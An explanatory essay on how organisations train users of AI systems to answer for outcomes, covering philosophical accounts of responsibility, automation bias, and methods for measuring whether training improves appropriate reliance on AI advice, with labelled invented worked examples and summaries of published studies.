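# Training and instructing users of AI systems to take responsibility for outcomes

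## What a user needs before they can answer for an outcome

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) systems often train the people who work with them, partly so that those people can take responsibility for the outcomes. A user is a person who works with an AI system's output or directs its actions, such as a radiologist with a diagnostic tool or a programmer with a coding agent. The developer builds the system. The deployer, such as a hospital, a bank or a public agency, puts it to use and assigns people to work with it. Some of them may be assigned to human oversight, which means they monitor the system and can intervene when something goes wrong. Training for these roles ranges from general courses on AI to practice in simulators. Most of it is based on the assumption that people can more fairly answer for a system's results if they know more about the system. How far that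 is true depends on what responsibility requires.

Suppose an emergency physician orders a CT scan of a patient's head at a hospital that has recently changed its scanner. An AI tool highlights suspect regions and returns a low probability of bleeding. The physician, who has a full waiting room, accepts the result and sends the patient home, but the tool has missed a bleed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a tool of this kind to illustrate how oversight works, though the case here is invented. The fault is realistic, since *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) mentions an AI system for eye scans that worked well on images from one machine but not on images from another.

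The physician is causally responsible for the harm, since a different decision would have led to treatment. So are the developer, who chose the training images, and the hospital, which bought the tool and then replaced the scanner. Moral responsibility is narrower and concerns whether people may fairly blame the physician or ask her to explain what she believed and intended. Legal responsibility depends on the rules a court applies, and professional responsibility on the standards of an employer or licensing body. A person can have one kind of responsibility without another. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that tort law and strict liability may require only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Someone may therefore owe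 the patient compensation even if nobody deserves blame.

### Knowledge, control and the responsibility gap

People are usually morally responsible for an outcome only if they knew, or could have known, what mattered to it (the knowledge condition) and could have changed it (the control condition). In the physician's case, much depends on what she could have known. Her ignorance is a poor excuse if the hospital had warned its staff about the new scanner and she skipped the briefing, but if nobody had tested the tool on that scanner, she had no way to find out. Training adds to what a user knows and to what others may reasonably expect her to know.

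The two conditions also interact in people's perceptions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured perceptions, so it cannot establish who was responsible, but it suggests that people may see instruction as mattering less when they have no real decision to make.

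Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that for some machines nobody meets the two conditions. With an ordinary device, on his account, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it specifies what the device will do in normal use. A man who burns down his house with a candle answers for the fire, but the manufacturer answers if the candle explodes. With machine learning, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what the system will do in a given case. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights spread across the whole network, so nobody can inspect them to find out what it has or hasn't learned. A system that goes on learning during use also changes after it leaves the manufacturer's hands. Matthias's "responsibility gap" is the class of harms that nobody can answer for because nobody had enough control.

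One of Matthias's examples is a program that identifies lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. Matthias rejects the idea of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because the program serves remote areas that have no such expert, and a clinic that had one would not need the program.

That reply is weak when a hospital physician is at the bedside, but another of Matthias's claims applies to her. He holds that statistics about a machine's performance don't help settle responsibility, because they don't guarantee against errors. Yet much of what anyone can teach about an AI tool is statistical, for example that it misses small bleeds more often than large ones. If he is right, no amount of such teaching would satisfy the knowledge condition for a single output. *On the Quest for Effectiveness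 in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets a lower bar: a person may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation, provided she knows enough to achieve the relevant objectives. This standard fits ordinary practice better, since physicians act every day on laboratory tests with known error rates, and colleagues judge them by how they handled the uncertainty. The argument for a responsibility gap is also strongest where a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias grants that people can run test cases on a network whose weights stay fixed and observe the output, and a user can learn from the results.

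### Tracking and tracing

Matthias saw a gap, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven asked what must be true of a system, and of the people around it, for humans to remain in control. They started from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has knowingly adopted a random process, and so is still responsible for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory to processes that include a machine, and arrived at two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

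Tracking requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts in the world. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies without error, but it relied on the snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A tool that had learned some peculiarity of an old scanner would fail in the same way when the scanner was replaced. Training users cannot repair this, because tracking depends on how the system and its surroundings are built, but a trained user can recognise the conditions in which tracking fails and keep the system out of them.

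Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military examples, nobody meets this condition. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for it, while the commanders accept that role but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. The same could easily happen between a developer and a physician. In such cases, training should give the person who will have to answer for the system an understanding of its limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accordingly call for new systems of training and licensing for users.

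Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash and still be responsible, because he chose to drink. Users, they argue, are similarly obliged to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who skips that check may be responsible for a collision that the system later prevents him from avoiding. Designers, in turn, must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. If the physician had the chance to learn how the tool behaves and did not take it, her responsibility may trace back to that omission, but if the hospital never offered her the chance, responsibility traces back to the hospital.

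More recent work applies these ideas to AI agents, which take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the task is better described as closing a "control-gap", which means building systems whose risk is morally acceptable, than as finding someone to blame for harm. By that measure, training users is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk.

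### What training can and cannot supply

Sterz and colleagues give the most useful account for working out what training contributes. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person is effective at it if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They define moral responsibility as the first three together. Epistemic access corresponds to the knowledge condition. Causal power and self-control make up the control condition, with causal power depending on the situation and self-control on the person. All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context.

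Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button; for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that a member of staff can disregard the ranking and report the problem. A mere observer has no causal power, and neither does a person with what the authors call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. They suggest that training could help even here, by teaching manoeuvres that increase a person's influence. This is true within narrow limits, since training can show a physician how to override a tool but cannot create the override, give her the authority to use it or add minutes to the consultation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking for authority to halt the action, access to the relevant state of the system, tools to change it, and time to intervene.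 Where a person lacks any of these, one remedy it proposes is to move the responsibility to the role that already holds the controls. The European Union's AI Act likewise lists authority and support alongside training among an overseer's needs.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation in which one has to decide, including what the system is doing, which risks exist, which interventions are available and what effects they will have. Training can teach a system's capacities, its typical failures and the meaning of its scores, but this knowledge is general. Users have to get the facts of the particular case from the screen, the patient and the colleagues on duty, so a well-trained user with a poor display may still not know enough to decide. Instruction about AI also does not replace knowledge of the field. Sterz and colleagues note that physicians with much experience of a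 disease more readily recognise a wrong diagnosis of it than physicians with little, and such experience takes years to acquire.

A person has self-control, in their sense, if she can decide on any available course of action and then follow through. Boredom or severe lack of sleep can remove it. If supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will inevitably wander, the oversight fails however conscientious the person is. Training can teach people to notice earlier that their attention is slipping, but shortening the night shift or making the work less dull requires changing the design of the job.

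Fitting intentions are aims that suit the role, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce risk. Instruction helps when people have misunderstood the job, such as a physician who believes that the purpose of reviewing AI results is to clear the queue. It helps less when incentives discourage good oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must correct unfair rankings of applicants and also invite only the best candidates, and who may neglect the correction because the two goals appear to conflict. They also warn that people who must file a report each time they override a system may stop overriding it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making oversight work motivating and satisfying could make fitting intentions more likely, though it may not stop people with ill intentions or conflicting interests. A training course is unlikely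 to achieve more than such changes to the job.

Sterz and colleagues make the conceptual claim that training could in principle serve all four conditions. They add that linking particular measures to particular conditions will sometimes need considerable empirical research. They also say the positive effects found for training so far seem inconsistent.

### Blame without control

Accidents tend to expose overseers who have the title but little of the power. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for the failure of an automated system over which they had limited control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

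Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps. News reports blamed the accident on human error, although the plant's managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation handed over control, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news coverage focused more on the pilots than on the fact that Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Under US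 federal rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating an aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. In Elish's view, responsibility has not kept up as control has become distributed.

Training users without giving them control can make this worse. Elish does not argue this herself, but one of her comparisons supports it. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, to give patients massive overdoses. Patients' reports of pain were the technicians' only sign of the malfunction, and the manufacturer took the blame. At Three Mile Island, the operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it, and they took the blame. Elish gives another reason for the difference, that the overdoses came to light slowly, after months of inquiry. A handful of accidents cannot prove a rule, but people seem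 more exposed to blame when they know about a danger but can do little about it. A course on AI errors alone puts users in that position. After the missed bleed, the hospital can produce a certificate showing that the physician had learned about the tool's limits, but it has no record that she lacked time. Gaube and colleagues regard arrangements that give people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm as an illusion of human control.

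Users still need training, and the French investigators listed insufficient training among the causes of the Air France crash. But the first step is to establish what users can actually do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a simple check for software teams, which is to ask the people involved when they believe human approval is required. If their answers differ, they do not share an understanding of who is responsible for what.

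### Why users with control still accept wrong output

The physician might have had time, authority and a radiologist on call, and still accepted the wrong result. Much of the vocabulary for such failures predates current AI and comes from decades of research on how people work with automation in aircraft, nuclear plants and industrial process control.

A mental model is a user's working beliefs about what a system does, when it fails and why. The operators at Three Mile Island believed that a full tank meant enough water. The physician may have believed that the tool was good at finding bleeds, which was true until the scanner changed, and that belief gave her no reason to look again.

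Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice instead of searching and judging for oneself. Sterz and colleagues quote a standard definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Challen and colleagues report that, among clinicians, the effect is said to be strongest when the automated advice is that a case is normal, as it was here. Complacency, a related idea, means checking an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. According to the same article, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

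The comparison with the failure rate matters in that definition because checking less is not by itself a fault. Sterz and colleagues observe that it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when a system works well. Checking less becomes a problem when a long run without bad consequences leads people to stop almost altogether, which automation researchers have called "learned carelessness".

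Reliance describes what the user finally does with the output. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, under-reliance is rejecting right output, and appropriate reliance is accepting right output and rejecting wrong output. The physician over-relied on the tool. If that experience led her to ignore it, and she overruled a correct warning the following week, she would be under-relying on it. An evaluator who knows the correct diagnoses can count both kinds of error over a series of cases, but can't tell from the count how they came about, because a physician who studied the scan closely and still agreed with the wrong result is counted the same as one who never opened the image.

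## How to measure whether training has worked

Evidence that training has worked must come from people's decisions. Asking participants what they thought of a course is the quickest way to evaluate it, and their answers may help the trainer improve the slides, but a physician can enjoy a session on AI errors and still accept the next wrong result. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude, and points out that one can occur without the other. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best option.

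People's own accounts of their behaviour are a poor substitute for observing it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares how far people said they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Questionnaires on AI literacy (general knowledge and skill in using and judging AI systems) have a similar weakness. A meta-analysis cited in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) found that most of these questionnaires ask people to rate themselves, and that evidence of their validity is limited.

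A quiz can show that teaching has failed, since a physician who does not know what a tool's score means is unlikely to use it well. But a good result shows little about what she will do at work. She may know that the tool is unreliable on scans from a new machine but fail to notice, on a busy evening, that a scan came from one. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which a written checklist of visual cues, without examples or feedback, did not significantly improve participants' ability to spot AI-generated images, though many of them could probably have passed a quiz on the checklist.

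### Accuracy and the two reliance ratios

Most researchers look at decisions, but often only at how many were correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. Average accuracy can mislead because most AI systems in use are right more often than wrong, so anything that makes people accept more advice tends to raise the average. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, adding explanations to AI advice raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against reading the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people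 tell correct advice from incorrect.

Schemmer and colleagues propose a finer measure, for which the user has to decide twice. She first gives her own answer, then sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Without the first answer, an evaluator cannot know whether a physician who accepted a wrong result had been talked out of a correct diagnosis or would have missed the bleed anyway. Schemmer and colleagues regard that difference as important from an ethical point of view. They set aside the cases in which the user and the AI agree from the start, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

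- **Relative AI reliance** is the number of cases in which the user was wrong, the AI was right and the user switched, divided by all cases in which the user was wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the number of cases in which the user was right, the AI was wrong and the user held firm, divided by all cases in which the user was right and the AI was wrong.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. A user who scored 1 on both would always know whether to rely on the AI's advice or their own judgment. Schemmer and colleagues consider this a theoretical ideal, because some AI errors are random and give no sign that anything is wrong.

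In their own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its advice, relative AI reliance was 38.9%, compared with 29.6% without highlighting. Relative self-reliance did not differ significantly, and neither did the accuracy of the final answers (56.3% with highlighting, 53.9% without). An evaluator who looked only at final accuracy would have missed the change in behaviour.

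One ratio can also rise at the expense of the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw explanations based on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. Measuring only one ratio would have made the examples look like a success or a failure, depending on the ratio.

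The ratios also leave out cases where the person and the tool agree at first, such as when a physician misses a bleed, sees that the tool has missed it too, looks again and finds it. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases deliberately because they regard them as collaboration rather than reliance. They are worth counting separately in an evaluation of training, since a course may well teach people to look again.

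### A worked example

Suppose a hospital tests its physicians on the same kinds of cases before and after a course. The invented figures below cover only the 80 cases in each test where the physicians' first answer differed from the AI's.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| User wrong, AI right (60 cases): user switches | 45 (75%) | 36 (60%) |
| User right, AI wrong (20 cases): user holds firm | 8 (40%) | 14 (70%) |
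| Correct final answers (of 80) | 53 | 50 |

The physicians now catch six more AI errors, but they also reject good advice nine more times, so they end up with three fewer correct answers. This drop in accuracy doesn't settle whether the course did harm, because the two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful. The course helped overall only if accepting an AI error is more than 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting good advice.

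In a hospital, whether training has worked may depend on the kind of advice the AI gives. A physician who rejects a correct all-clear may waste half an hour of a radiologist's time, but rejecting a correct warning may deprive the patient of the chance of treatment. The hospital should therefore calculate the ratios separately for warnings and all-clears. It should also decide how serious each kind of error is before it sees the results, so that nobody can adjust those judgments to make the training look effective.

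The threshold also rises with the AI's accuracy. Suppose both ratios stayed the same, but the AI was right in 180 of the disagreements instead of 60 and still wrong in 20. Training would then lead physicians to reject good advice 27 more times to catch the same six errors. It would be worthwhile only if accepting an error did more than 4.5 times as much harm as rejecting good advice.

Published experiments often show participants far more AI errors than they would meet in practice. The AI in the hotel review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected the reviews so that it was right in only half of them, which gave them enough errors to study. To estimate what the same behaviour would achieve at work, an evaluator has to reweight the results by the real error rate and assume that people who meet fewer errors would behave the same way.

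### Discernment or distrust

After the course, the physicians in the example accepted less advice of every kind. They may have become better at recognising wrong advice, or simply more suspicious. Signal detection theory, which researchers use in fields from radar to medical diagnosis, separates these explanations. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to people who receive advice from an AI system. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit, and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is the ability to tell correct advice from wrong:

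d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A user who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, however much or little she accepts. Response bias is the general readiness to accept. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) gives a common formula for it:

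β = exp(−0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] × d′)

Applied to advice, a β below 1 means that the user leans towards accepting, and a β above 1 that she leans towards rejecting.

Before the course, the physicians' hit rate was 75% and their false-alarm rate 60%, which gives a d′ of 0.42 and a β of 0.82. Afterwards the rates were 60% and 30%, giving a d′ of 0.78 and a β of 1.11. They had become both better at telling good advice from bad and more suspicious of advice in general. If they had only become more suspicious, accepting 36 of the 60 pieces of good advice with d′ still at 0.42, they would have rejected the wrong advice in about 11 of the 20 cases. About half of the improvement from 8 to 14 rejections therefore came from distrust, which a one-line warning might have produced at much lower cost.

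The same calculation can show what kind of training a group needs. Berger and colleagues analysed 10 datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When correct AI advice contradicted people's first answer, they adopted it in only 34% of cases. When wrong advice contradicted a correct first answer, they kept their own answer in 80%. These pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.43, almost the same as that of the invented physicians before their course, although the physicians accepted far more advice. The first situation made up 21% of all cases and the second 13%. These rates imply that people ended up with a wrong answer in about 14% of all cases because they rejected correct advice, and in under 3% because they accepted wrong advice. A course that warned them against trusting AI would probably have made their results worse.

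Some courses have improved people's discernment but also made them more suspicious. Kamali and colleagues describe earlier training on faces that made people nearly 20 percentage points better at identifying AI-generated ones but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. Their own study had a better result. They gave 32 US government intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on the typical flaws of AI-generated images, and tested them on 40 images before it and 40 others after it. Accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, mostly because the analysts became 14.2 points better at recognising real images. With so few analysts the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain on real images runs from 0.7 to 27.7 points.

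In a small test, a trained user may accept none of the wrong advice, which makes her false-alarm rate zero and d′ infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. With 20 wrong outputs and none accepted, the rate becomes 0.5 ÷ 21, or 2.4%. d′ can then be calculated, but the result still rests on 20 cases.

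These methods all require cases with a known right answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, observe that the output of large language models can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, so accepting it is not always clearly right or wrong. For open-ended writing, Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured how closely people's texts resembled an AI suggestion in wording, structure and sentiment. People who saw a complete suggestion wrote texts that were more like it. But the researchers had checked the suggestions and removed any errors, so the resemblance is evidence of influence but not of over-reliance. To measure discernment in such work, a trainer could put factual errors in the draft and count how many the user corrects, which avoids having to judge matters of taste.

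### How much of the outcome depends on the user

Better discernment improves decisions, but it does not follow that the user has much influence on them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of that influence, which they call causal responsibility. For a system that classifies cases and leaves the final choice to a person, let Y be the system's classification and Z the action that follows. The person's share of responsibility is then

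Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y) / H(Z)

H(Z), the entropy of the action, measures how uncertain an observer would be about the action beforehand. It equals −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each possible action. H(Z/Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the system's classification. Douer and Meyer assume that nothing else affects the action, so they attribute the remaining uncertainty to the person. In systems that automate more of the task, the same formula takes account of everything the machine has measured, inferred and selected.

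Suppose a tool flags half of all scans, and a physician follows its suggestion for 90% of flagged scans and 90% of unflagged ones. Before the tool reports, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about what she will decide. Afterwards, 0.47 bits of that remain, so her share of the decision is 47%. If she follows the tool in 99% of cases, her share is 8%. If she always follows it, her share is zero, even though she could overrule it.

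A sensible person would do this with a tool much better than she is. In Douer and Meyer's model, the user combines her own observation with the tool's classification. When a good tool reports a bleed, she needs much more evidence of her own to disagree than to agree. The better the tool is compared with her, the less often her own observation leads her to depart from its output. Douer and Meyer compare the two by the ratio of their sensitivities, where d′ now refers to telling bleeds from healthy scans rather than good advice from bad. If the tool's d′ is more than twice the user's, her share of the responsibility falls below 20%, and above three times it is close to zero. If the tool's d′ is less than a third of hers, she is almost fully responsible.

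In the model, teaching the physician to read scans better raises her share because she has more to contribute. But if she has underrated a tool that is much better than she is, teaching her this will lower her share, even though her decisions improve. However, users overrule even a superior system more often when they judge the seriousness of different errors very differently from its designers. Douer and Meyer calculate that with a tool three times as sensitive as the user, a large difference of this kind raises the user's share from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. A hospital that teaches its physicians to fear missed bleeds far more than the developer did may therefore increase their influence, but also cause more false alarms.

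Deployers should not treat the measure as a score to maximise. A physician who ignored the tool and decided at random would have a share of 100%, because the formula counts all influence, good or bad. The measure also depends on strong assumptions: the user is rational and knows how good the system is, her information is independent of the system's, and conditions are stable. A physician who looks at the same scan as the tool probably contributes less than the model implies. Conditions are not stable while people are learning, so Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation until the result settles. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) compares the model's predictions with people's behaviour and with how responsible they feel.

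Even so, the measure is useful before anyone designs a course. If even the best possible user would have a share of only 5%, training cannot make a user an effective check on the system. Douer and Meyer warn that calling such a person responsible may expose them to unjustified legal liability and to self-blame.

### A trial that isolates the training

To find out whether a course caused a change, an evaluator needs to know what would have happened without it. The clearest way is to randomly assign users to receive the training or not, then give both groups a mix of correct and incorrect AI output. Suppose the percentages in the worked example came from two such groups. They show how often people accepted advice that contradicted their first answer.

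| | AI output correct | AI output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained users | 75% | 60% |
| Trained users | 60% | 30% |

The evaluator needs all four figures. If the evaluator had tested only wrong output, the course would have looked like a great success, but a course that told people never to trust AI would have too. If the evaluator had tested only correct output, the course would have looked like a failure. Together, the four figures show that the gap between how often people accepted correct output and how often they accepted wrong output grew from 15 to 30 percentage points.

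If all the physicians in a trial have taken the course and only the AI output varies, only the bottom row remains. The evaluator learns that trained users still accept three in ten wrong outputs, which a hospital would want to know before relying on their checks. But the evaluator can't tell whether the course halved that figure, left it unchanged or raised it.

Testing the same people before and after a course is a partial remedy. Kamali and colleagues split their images into two sets and randomly assigned which set each analyst saw first. They could then compare answers to the same image from people who had and had not yet taken the lesson, so the difficulty of the images could not explain the improvement. But every analyst had judged 40 images before the second test, and the practice may have helped. A comparison group that judged both sets with an unrelated lesson in between would have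 shown how much the practice helped.

Ideally, the AI tool's result on each scan is correct for half of the users in each group and wrong for the other half, so that errors don't fall only on the hardest scans. Users who don't get the training should still learn how to operate the tool, because otherwise the trial also measures whether they can operate it.

It also matters to a deployer whether the effect of training lasts (retention) and whether users apply what they have learned to new cases in real work (transfer). Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation of Facebook's tips for spotting false news, which improved people's ability to tell true from false headlines by 26.5% in the United States. The improvement did not last, and the tips had no effect among people who rarely used social media. The study of the analysts' course could not show whether its effect lasts, since the lesson and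 both rounds of images took only 90 minutes. The researchers did check that their result held without the few test images that had also appeared in the slides.

Testing analysts on new images is only a first step towards measuring whether training transfers to their work. The analysts had unlimited time and knew they were looking for fakes, which made up about half of the images. At work they would have less time and fewer reminders. Other studies are no closer to ordinary working conditions. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used people without relevant expertise, and that few researchers had tracked reliance over time. Most of the studies also asked for a first answer before showing the advice, whereas many tools at work show theirs immediately. A user who has already committed to an answer may examine the advice differently.

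It would be better to test both groups again some months later, using new cases and, if possible, a tool that has changed since the first test. The untrained group must not take the course before then. Employers often want to offer it to them right after the first test, which is fair to the staff but leaves no comparison group for the second.

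## Courses on how AI works and fails

AI literacy courses are the most general kind of training because they are not tied to any one product. A hospital could give the same course to physicians, billing staff and managers before deciding which tools to buy. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people who know how AI systems work, and what they can and cannot do, can make better-informed decisions about when to rely on them. They want this teaching to build on what users already know, hold their interest and reach a broad public.

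Researchers have seldom checked whether learning how AI works and fails changes what people do. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) note in *Train Yourself as an LLM* that researchers typically evaluate AI literacy tools only by asking participants how literate they have become. A few recent studies have looked at behaviour in schools, online and among physicians.

### What the courses contain

Many recent courses cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and begin by explaining how a model produces text. The developer trains the model on a large collection of writing, from which it learns which words tend to follow which. When a user enters a prompt, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention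 does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, explained this to Estonian pupils with the unfinished sentence "The dog is ___". Most people would complete it with "furry" or "loyal" and hardly anyone with "bottle", and ChatGPT's training leads it to assign probabilities that follow a similar pattern.

This explains much of why the models err. The procedure favours a plausible continuation, and nothing in it checks the result against the facts. A model can therefore invent a reference that reads as fluently as a real one, an error researchers call hallucination. In one of Puppart and Aru's examples, ChatGPT described Jaan Tõnisson, an Estonian statesman, as a wrestler. Their text also covered mistakes in logic and arithmetic, and social biases that the model had absorbed from its training data. They warned that the errors are hard to predict, because ChatGPT may explain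 quantum physics correctly and then fail a simple puzzle. A user who has seen several good answers may therefore wrongly trust the next one.

The practical part of a course usually starts with prompting. Puppart and Aru divided a prompt into an instruction, the context, the text to work on and the desired form of the answer, and showed common faults such as vague or contradictory requests. Leading questions are another fault. Asking whether an essay is well written nudges the model towards "yes", so it is better to ask for an evaluation and suggestions.

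Most courses then explain how to check the output. Puppart and Aru advised pupils to ask the same question several times in different words, to ask for the reasoning and to verify facts elsewhere. Asking for the reasoning has limited value. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may be inconsistent or may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that users are often unaware of this. They also doubt that published test results help the general public, since few people know what an accuracy of 85% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test for language models, means for their own questions. They suggest that courses include plain summaries of how well a model is likely to perform.

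Some courses add supervised practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then worked in a web application with a built-in chatbot.

### From knowledge to behaviour

Understanding next-token prediction prevents harm only if the user remembers the lesson while reading a fluent answer, suspects that this particular answer is wrong, finds a way to check it, has the skill to carry out the check and acts on the result. A course can fail at any of these steps.

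A general warning that AI makes mistakes gives people reason to doubt every answer but does not help them decide which ones to doubt. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau had people classify images with advice from an AI system, which they deliberately made less reliable as the experiment went on. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

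More specific teaching may do better. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions on Australian adults without a university education. Both versions made people less inclined to ask it about high-risk problems, and neither affected their willingness to ask about low-risk ones. A course should have this selective effect, but the researchers measured only intentions, and people may act differently when they have a worrying symptom.

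The advice to check sources also has problems. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They asked 46 physicians to answer each question alone, judge whether the citations supported the system's answer, and then answer again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The citations were a useful clue to whether the system was right. It was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the physicians who judged the citations found one that supported the answer, and on 65.8% where they did not.

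But the citations also made errors more convincing. When a physician had the right answer and the system had the wrong one, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, so the questions with seemingly supportive citations may have been harder. Still, these physicians had looked at the source and considered whether it supported the answer, as most courses recommend. A course could add that a genuine source may not apply to the patient, and that a user should also look for evidence against the answer.

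Familiarity with AI has been linked both to following its recommendations less and to greater overconfidence. Puppart and Aru cite a study of clinicians choosing treatments, in which those who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose in line with the AI's recommendation than those who were extremely familiar with it. In *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, Neuroscience News reports a study in which AI-literate ChatGPT users overestimated their own performance more than novices did. These results don't show what a course would achieve, because people who have chosen to learn about AI differ from others in many ways.

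### Two studies in schools

Puppart and Aru tested their lesson on pupils in their last year of school, most aged 18. All the pupils read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. One group, chosen at random, also read how ChatGPT works, how to write prompts, where it fails and how to check its answers. This group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading, and the control group, which read only the introduction, spent 0.9 minutes.

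The pupils then worked on eight mathematical puzzles from a competition for younger children. Below each puzzle they saw a screenshot of a real answer from GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model of the time. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. A pupil could either accept the answer or reject it and choose from four other options.

Pupils who had read the full text adopted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group. With only 36 pupils in the analysis, this difference could easily be due to chance. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13, so a useful effect remains possible. Pupils who had read the full text also rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1% in the control group, a statistically significant difference. Puppart and Aru excluded five pupils who rushed through the full text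 in under 30 seconds, which should, if anything, have made the text look more effective.

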